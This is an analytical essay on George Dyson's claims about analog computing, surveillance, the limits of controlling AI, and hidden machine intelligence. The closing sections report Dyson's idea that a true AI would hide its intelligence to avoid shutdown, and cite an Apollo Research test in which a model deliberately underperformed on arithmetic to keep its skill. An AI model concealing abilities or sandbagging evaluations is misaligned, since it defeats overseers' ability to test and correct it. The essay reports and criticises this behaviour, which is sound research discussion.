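The second result has now occurred in practice. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, describe how Google changed the routes its map recommended in ten large US cities. The researchers picked about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and penalized them in the routing program, so that it preferred other routes that took about as long. They applied the change on alternate days for six months. It altered fewer than 2 percent of trips, and typical speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2 percent. Across all the affected roads, the gain was about 0.35 percent. The change was deliberately mild, so these small effects do not show how much traffic Google could move with a stronger one.

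So somebody is at the controls, although the controls do not determine where each car goes. *Childhood's End* partly admits this. Dyson writes that we are "fooling ourselves" if we imagine individuals behind the curtain, and in the next sentence that "the new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Both statements can be true only if "in control" means something different in each. A company can own a system, profit from it and change its settings without choosing or foreseeing most of what happens in it. This reading makes the essay's claim about a few powerful companies compatible with its claim about undirected networks, but it also makes "No one is at the controls" an exaggeration.

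Whether a company can adjust its system also matters for Dyson's view that governments are falling behind because they are loyal to "antiquated models and control systems". He gives no example. If a company can change a setting that moves traffic, a government can at least try to order the change, but it could do little about a system that nobody could adjust.

### The argument over "analog"

Dyson presented the analog thesis in the 2019 talk to scientists and engineers, who received it skeptically. When Hillis asked whether he was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete, Dyson said, "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it."

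Hillis then separated three things that people call analog: (1) continuous signals, (2) a computation whose structure resembles what it represents, as a map resembles the land, and (3) a program built into the structure of a system, not stored separately as in a conventional computer. These do not have to go together. A map printed in dots, for example, resembles the land but is not continuous. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that how a system is organized matters more than whether it is analog or digital.

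Much of the dispute was about continuous signals, because Dyson had claimed that even the smallest analog system has "the full power of the continuum". A line contains infinitely many points, and so does any piece of it. Hillis answered that this is not true of a real signal, since cutting it in half doubles the proportion of noise. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, said that in an analog device the size of the random fluctuations multiplied by the power consumed is constant, so halving the fluctuations doubles the power. By this rule, making a signal a thousand times more precise takes a thousand times the power. A digital machine needs only ten more bits for each number, because ten bits distinguish 1,024 levels.

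Seth Lloyd, also a physicist at MIT, said that Claude Shannon had settled the question in the 1940s. Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a continuous signal with limited power and some noise can carry only a limited number of bits. For the standard kind of random noise, the limit is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry at most 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 29,900 bits a second. Doubling the strength of the signal raises this only to about 32,900. The voltage on the line can take infinitely many values, but the person at the other end cannot tell most of them apart.

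This refutes the idea that continuous machines have an infinite resource that digital ones lack. It does not show that digital machines are always better, because the formula is about sending messages, not about the most efficient way to compute. Hillis agreed with Dyson that engineers had gone too far with digital technology, which uses a lot of power, but he did not think this was "anything fundamental about computation".

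The psychologist Tom Griffiths, who was in the room, described an experiment that offered evidence that nature is sometimes digital too. People copied slide-whistle sounds from one another. A slide whistle can play any pitch, but as the sounds passed from person to person, they soon broke up into a few distinct, repeated elements.

Dyson also brought in the continuum hypothesis. An infinite set is countable if its members can be put in a list, as the whole numbers can. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the points on a line cannot be listed, so there are more points than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the points on a line. Dyson said that it "has not been proved", which wrongly suggests that somebody may yet settle it using the standard axioms of mathematics. Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that those axioms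 cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that the axioms are consistent. The hypothesis is therefore independent of them, and settling it would take new axioms.

Dyson suggested, perhaps not quite seriously, that people were building a "medium-sized infinity" by adding 30 trillion transistors a second. However, the number of transistors will always be finite.

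### Analog and digital in 2026

Dyson has so far been wrong about continuous signals, since the leading AI models of 2026 are neural networks that run on digital chips and store every connection strength as a string of bits. Defining "analog" by resemblance does not help him much either, because the definition fits both the live traffic map and a weather forecast, which comes from an ordinary digital program.

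Dyson was closest to right about programs built into structure. A model's abilities lie in its trained connections, not in rules a programmer wrote, and his 2015 description of analog processes running on digital components fits this fairly well. But in *The Third Law* he expected progress from chips that were themselves neural networks, and treated digital simulations of neural networks, the approach that succeeded, as a stage that was about to pass.

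In *Childhood's End*, Dyson told those seeking true machine intelligence to look to analog computing. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, later concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) wrote that analog hardware could learn with very little power by exploiting the quirks of each device, but what it learned would be lost when the device failed. Another device could acquire the knowledge only by slowly imitating the first. Digital copies of a model are identical, so thousands of them can train on different data and combine what they learn by averaging the changes to their connections. They can also use backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Hinton said it scales much better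 than any method yet found for analog hardware.

The advantages Hinton lists depend on storing the learned connection strengths as data in memory, separate from the machine. So even where Dyson was closest to being right, the program is built into the structure of the simulated network, not the chip.

Engineers are still interested in analog hardware because it could save power. In one common design, each memory cell stores a connection strength as its electrical conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from a column of cells add up in the wire. The chip can therefore do the multiplications and additions that make up most of a neural network's computation without moving the stored connection strengths. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*,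 cite projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a digital chip from 2020.

Dyson wrote in *Childhood's End* that analog computing "thrives on" errors and ambiguities, but language models trained on digital machines do not. In a simulation by Karfakis and Gupta, noise reduced the accuracy of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion connection strengths, from 74.4 to 27.0 percent. They brought it back to 72.2 percent by rearranging those strengths mathematically before storing them and undoing the rearrangement digitally afterward.

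Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested models on 16 real analog chips, which did the main multiplications while digital hardware did the rest. The score of Llama-3, a model with 8 billion parameters, fell from 74.8 to 51.2 percent on a test of school mathematics. The score of LLaDA, a model of similar size, fell only from 70.2 to 62.8 percent. Llama-3 writes one word or part of a word at a time and cannot revise it, so an early error affects everything after it, whereas LLaDA fills in a blank text over many rounds and leaves the uncertain places until later. This gives some support to Dyson's view that a system can be organized to tolerate errors, though LLaDA still did better without them.

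Commercial products are at an early stage. EnCharge AI announced an analog chip for laptops in May 2025, but Peddie (2026) reported in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* that by November 2026 it had announced no shipments, price or benchmarks. The company's chief executive says published analog chips reach 150 trillion operations per second per watt, counting only the multiplications. Peddie calculated that EnCharge's complete product reaches about 24, because memory, control and moving data also use power.

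Unconventional AI, a startup that raised $475 million in December 2025, is closer to what Dyson had in mind. According to The Algemeiner's *Unconventional AI Buys Israeli Chip Startup NeuReality to Speed Product Development* (2026), it wants to build chips whose simple parts interact and settle into a result without following programmed steps, using a thousandth of the energy of current chips. Its first models generate small images with up to 16,384 oscillators that affect one another, but Deutscher's *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (2026) notes that the oscillators are simulated.

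## 2013 to 2026: whether people can understand and govern intelligent machines

### Turing's theorem and the NSA

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was secretly collecting internet data on an enormous scale. The German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* commissioned an essay from Dyson, *NSA* (Dyson, 2013), which Edge also ran. Dyson argued that the agency ultimately wanted to learn what people were thinking, and that a good guess from their searches and contacts would be enough. He expected governments to move on from killing dangerous people to eliminating dangerous ideas, but thought they would fail because of a result Turing had proved in 1936.

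Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, what it will do, or even whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody wrote a checker that always correctly determined whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the checker on its own code, stops if the result is "runs forever", and runs forever if the result is "stops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

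The same reasoning applies to whether a program is dangerous. Any program that only calculates can be given a final command that erases the disk. The new program does harm only if the calculation stops, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also be a perfect detector of calculations that stop.

Dyson concluded that "no firewall that admits anything new can ever keep everything dangerous out". This is too strong, because although Turing proved that no checker can be right about every program, a checker can still approve the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. Linux, the operating system on most web servers, contains such a checker, called the verifier. Administrators can load small programs into the core of the system only after the verifier has established that they will finish and will not touch forbidden memory. The verifier has had bugs, and it rejects some harmless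 programs because it cannot prove them harmless.

Engineers can also prove a particular program correct. In 2009 an Australian team did this for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. They wrote an exact description of what the program should do, and then a computer-checked proof that the code always does it. The proof assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler had translated the code correctly. Turing's theorem did not prevent this because they needed a proof about only one program, which they had designed to be provable.

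Dyson also claimed that any system with absolute power to block dangerous ideas will block original ones too. The Linux verifier gives this claim some support, since it keeps out harmful programs but also rejects some harmless ones. The theorem does not directly apply, though, because ideas are not programs and nobody has an exact definition of a dangerous idea. Scientific American's *NSA and the problem of distinguishing good ideas from bad ones* credited Dyson with criticizing surveillance on "basic technical" grounds. Dyson came close to a better technical objection when he quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said the country needed a "Department of Homeland Arithmetic".

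Suppose 300 people in a population of 300 million are planning an attack, and a system flags 99 percent of them and only 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 297 plotters and about 3 million innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter. This problem follows from arithmetic, without any theorem about computation, and a faster computer does not fix it.

Dyson wanted to end the secrecy of the surveillance but not the surveillance itself. He suggested that the police might search a global store of internet data if an open court controlled access under open rules. His precedent was Corona, a secret American satellite program that returned its first film from space in 1960 after 13 failed attempts. The government declassified it in 1995, and anyone can now look at satellite pictures on Google Earth. Nicholas Carr, a writer on technology, wanted the same openness from internet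 companies, since the spy agencies were using systems those companies had built. In *Carr Responds to Dyson*, Carr (2013) recalled that in 2006 America Online released the searches of more than half a million members with their names removed. Reporters identified one of the members within hours. Open rules would make abuses easier to challenge, but they would not reduce the 3 million false alarms.

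### Three laws of artificial intelligence

Dyson makes a more general claim about the limits of control in *The Third Law*, where he gives three laws of AI. He attributes one to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and words it as "any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls". Ashby's own law of requisite variety is narrower and concerns how many different responses a regulator has.

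A regulator might have to keep a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, pointing to 0. One of eight possible disturbances moves the dial forward by 0 to 7 steps. The regulator has two responses: it can leave the dial alone or turn it back four steps. By turning 4, 5, 6 and 7 back, it can limit the outcomes to 0, 1, 2 and 3. No other pair of turns would do better. Any one turn sends different starting positions to different final positions, so with two responses, at most two of the eight disturbances can end in the same place, which leaves at least four outcomes. To return the dial to 0 every time, the regulator needs eight responses.

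A controller need not be as complex as the whole system. A house is full of air currents, furniture and people, but a thermostat with two responses, heat on and heat off, keeps it near 20 degrees in winter. This works because only the temperature matters, and cold nights and open windows both lower it. On a hot afternoon neither response cools the house, so the thermostat fails for the reason Ashby gave.

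The difference matters for AI. A company that lets an AI system pay its bills can cap each payment at $500 without knowing how the system works. But the cap will not stop the system from paying a swindler $400. Preventing that requires telling honest invoices from false ones, and false ones come in far more varieties.

Another law, which Dyson credits to von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest description, so any attempt to reduce its behavior to a formula only makes things more complicated. Von Neumann only raised this as a possibility. It may well be true of complete descriptions, although engineers often store a neural network's connection strengths in 4 bits each instead of 16, with little loss. But a useful description can be much simpler than the system it describes. One pressure reading is enough to decide whether a tire needs air, even though nobody could list the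 movements of all the molecules inside it.

The chapter takes its title from Dyson's own law that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. Dyson had already stated the law in *Engineers' Dreams*, where he called it "the paradox of artificial intelligence". Whether it is true depends on what "understand" means, and a chess program is a good test.

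If understanding means predicting each step, Dyson is close to right. Anyone who could predict every move of a program that beats the world champion could beat the champion too, by playing those moves. But understanding can also mean explaining the mechanism. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have predicted its moves, but they could explain how it chose them. It examined up to 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules the engineers had written or tuned. A third meaning is setting limits on behavior. A chess program that picks its moves from a list of legal ones will never make an illegal move, and people can be sure of this without knowing why it picks one move over another.

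Dyson could reply that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. But if a system stops counting as intelligent once people can explain it, the third law is true by definition and so provides no information about machines.

### Building what nobody understands

Dyson noted that the third law might comfort people who think nobody can build an intelligent machine before understanding intelligence, but he warned of a loophole: "It is entirely possible to build something without understanding it." Engineers now build large language models this way, without being able to interpret the billions of connection strengths that training produces. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* describes neural networks as "not so much designed as they are grown" and suggests that there will probably always be limits to explaining them.

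Dyson went on to write that "provably 'good' AI is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI "will always be a matter of faith, not proof". He is right about AI that is good in every situation, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it must prove, and nobody has one for "good". He is wrong if he means that nobody can prove anything important about a trained network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford examined small networks trained to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. But each network had only 300 internal units, and the method becomes much harder to use as networks grow.

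Some researchers therefore want a program outside the network to prove that its outputs are safe, so that nobody has to understand how the network chose them. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid. Engineers supply a mathematical model of how power flows through the lines, and a rule that no line may carry more than its rated load. A separate program passes on an instruction from the AI only if it can prove that, according to the model, the instruction will not overload any line.

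The weak point is the model, because the proof doesn't help if the model still includes a line that a falling tree has just cut. For an AI that gives people advice, engineers would need a model of how people will act on the advice, and nobody knows how to write one. By December 2026, no company had published such a guarantee for a general-purpose language model.

Mathematics is the easiest place to check an AI's work without understanding the AI. Some AI systems now write proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A mathematician still has to check that the statement in the code is the intended theorem, but does not need to know how the model found the proof.

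These checks show that the theorems are true, but they don't show that the model is safe. A dishonest person can write a correct proof, and a model that writes one could still leave a security hole in somebody's software. Lean can check a theorem because it has an exact statement of it, but most of what people ask AI systems to do has no such statement.

Interpretability research tries instead to explain what happens inside a network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers particular questions. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that stood for Texas, and then activity that led to the answer, Austin. They replaced the Texas activity with the pattern for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the Texas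 activity was a step in producing the answer and not just a pattern that accompanied it.

They also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it gave the wrong explanation, that it had carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

Researchers can explain some of what a large network does, which is more than the third law allows. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only part of the mechanism. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to partial methods they could test on practical safety problems. Nobody can yet rule out harmful behavior by reading a large model's connection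 strengths.

Most of engineering and medicine, though, relies on something between faith and proof. Doctors have used general anesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding how they cause unconsciousness. They rely on trials, known doses and watching the patient. This approach is harder to trust with AI, because an AI system, unlike an anesthetic, may act differently when it is being tested.

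### The AI that does not reveal itself

At the end of his earlier essay *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson wrote that he had wondered for 30 years what signs would reveal a true AI. He did not expect it to announce itself, since people might then try to pull the plug. He suggested looking for an unusual accumulation of wealth, an endless appetite for information, storage and processing, or an attempt to secure an uninterrupted power supply. But he suspected the real sign would be a circle of cheerful, contented and well-fed people around the AI. He called all this "a non-testable hypothesis, for now".

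Dyson was less guarded in the 2019 talk, where he said of AI, "I believe it exists, but we don't want proof." He cited a Scottish mathematician who had used game theory to prove that, if there is a God, the payoff is higher if God stays hidden. He thought the same was true of AI. In his view, the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, was backward, and the real test was whether a machine was "intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence".

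This talk of faith led Caroline Jones to ask her question about trusting AI. Dyson told her that he did not trust it, then explained that a lack of proof that something existed did not prove that it didn't. When Jones suggested that he was advocating "faith without worship", he agreed. By faith, then, Dyson meant believing that real AI already existed, not that it was kind.

He was right that lack of proof does not show that a hidden AI does not exist. But it is no reason to think that one does. Suppose somebody starts by giving a hidden AI 1 chance in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. New evidence changes the odds like this:

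new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the AI exists) ÷ (chance of the evidence if it does not)

Seeing no sign of an AI can never make its existence more likely. If the AI is sure to hide, people will see nothing whether or not it exists, so the odds that it exists stay at 1 to 99. If it might slip up, seeing nothing makes its existence slightly less likely.

The signs on Dyson's list are not much better evidence. In 2005 Google was making a lot of money, buying huge numbers of computers and looking after its staff very well, but a successful search company would do all this without a hidden mind.

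A more modest version of the idea can be tested. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems, gave several models arithmetic problems along with documents about what would happen afterward. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when the documents gave it reason to do well, but 34 percent when they indicated that the developers would remove its skill at arithmetic if it scored above 50 percent. The researchers could detect the hidden ability because they had seen the model use it under other conditions. The result supports Dyson's suspicion that a capable machine might conceal what it can do, but not his belief that one was already doing so in 2019.

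It also bears on policy, about which Dyson says little. A government cannot do much about an intelligence that leaves no trace, but it can require companies to test their models under varied conditions and report the results. It can also measure some of the things on the 2005 list. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The rule works rather like a thermostat, since it acts on one number and needs no theory of intelligence. It is crude, because training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

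Dyson made his most specific proposal about machines in the NSA essay, where he called on the United States to give up weaponized code and autonomous weapons, "unilaterally if need be". He pointed to the near-universal agreement not to return to the poison gas of the First World War. Some governments have used gas despite that agreement, and code is easier to copy and hide than a chemical plant.

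Otherwise he mostly doubts that government can keep up, as he did in 1998. In the Singularity Weblog interview *George Dyson on Turing's Cathedral*, he said that there was "no way to completely govern the digital universe" and that it would always be a wildness. This is probably true, but incomplete government can still help, as speed limits save lives even though no government completely governs its roads.

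### *Analogia* and after

In *Analogia*, Dyson (2020) turned the argument into a history of people, nature and machines in four epochs. In the first, people had only what they could make by hand, and nature was in control. In the second, machines helped to make other machines, and in the third, digital codes began to copy themselves. In the fourth, which Dyson thinks has begun, machines take the side of nature and people are "still in the loop but no longer in control". He says people blame "the algorithm" or its owners because they do not realize that no identifiable algorithm is in control.

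Most of this restates *Childhood's End*. The traffic example counts against it in the same way, because an owner can change a system without controlling everything in it. The new idea is that the fourth epoch returns people to the world of the first, in which they lived among powers they neither controlled nor fully understood. Dyson finds this less alarming than most writers on AI do, and advises looking back to the first epoch to learn how to live in the fourth.

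He also writes that the belief that AI can be programmed to do people's bidding may prove as unfounded as the belief that some people were born slaves. This comparison confuses the ability to control with the right to control, since slaveholders often controlled people they had no right to control.

One of the book's historical examples also fits the thesis badly. The Marginalian's *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future* (2021) retells Dyson's account of a network that sent Morse code by reflected sunlight across 60,000 square miles in 1886. The US Army used it to hunt the last free Apaches, 38 men, women and children. It is a chilling story about communication and control, but the Army was clearly in charge of the network.

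Maria Popova of The Marginalian loved *Analogia* and wished she had written it. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and called it "lively, if deeply strange". The library journal Choice highly recommended it to all readers. Booklist also liked it, but found it "less a scientific argument" than an attempt to make peace with the smallness of humanity.

The most useful criticism came from the science writer Tom Chivers (2020) in *Where will our inventions lead?*. He thought the chapters on Dyson's youth were wonderful, especially the years of building kayaks and living in a tree house. But he kept waiting for Dyson to explain how the historical essays fitted together, and Dyson never did. Chivers compared the book to "a series of introductions to some great work that never arrives". He also found the closing warning, that the machines called servers have become masters, rather generic. His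 criticism of the argument seems fair, since the book's epochs put Dyson's earlier claims in order without adding much evidence for them.

Dyson appears to have published little or nothing about AI in his own words since 2023. The photographer Christopher Michel visited him one April and described their conversation in a profile, *George Dyson: The Canoe and the Code*. The profile is undated, but Malik (2025) quoted its passage about AI in *George Dyson on AI* on 28 May 2025. According to Michel, Dyson worries less about the usual apocalyptic scenarios than about "Good AI" that works so well that people gradually hand over their judgment, critical thinking and even curiosity to it. The passage is Michel's paraphrase of Dyson and does not include his view of any particular AI system.
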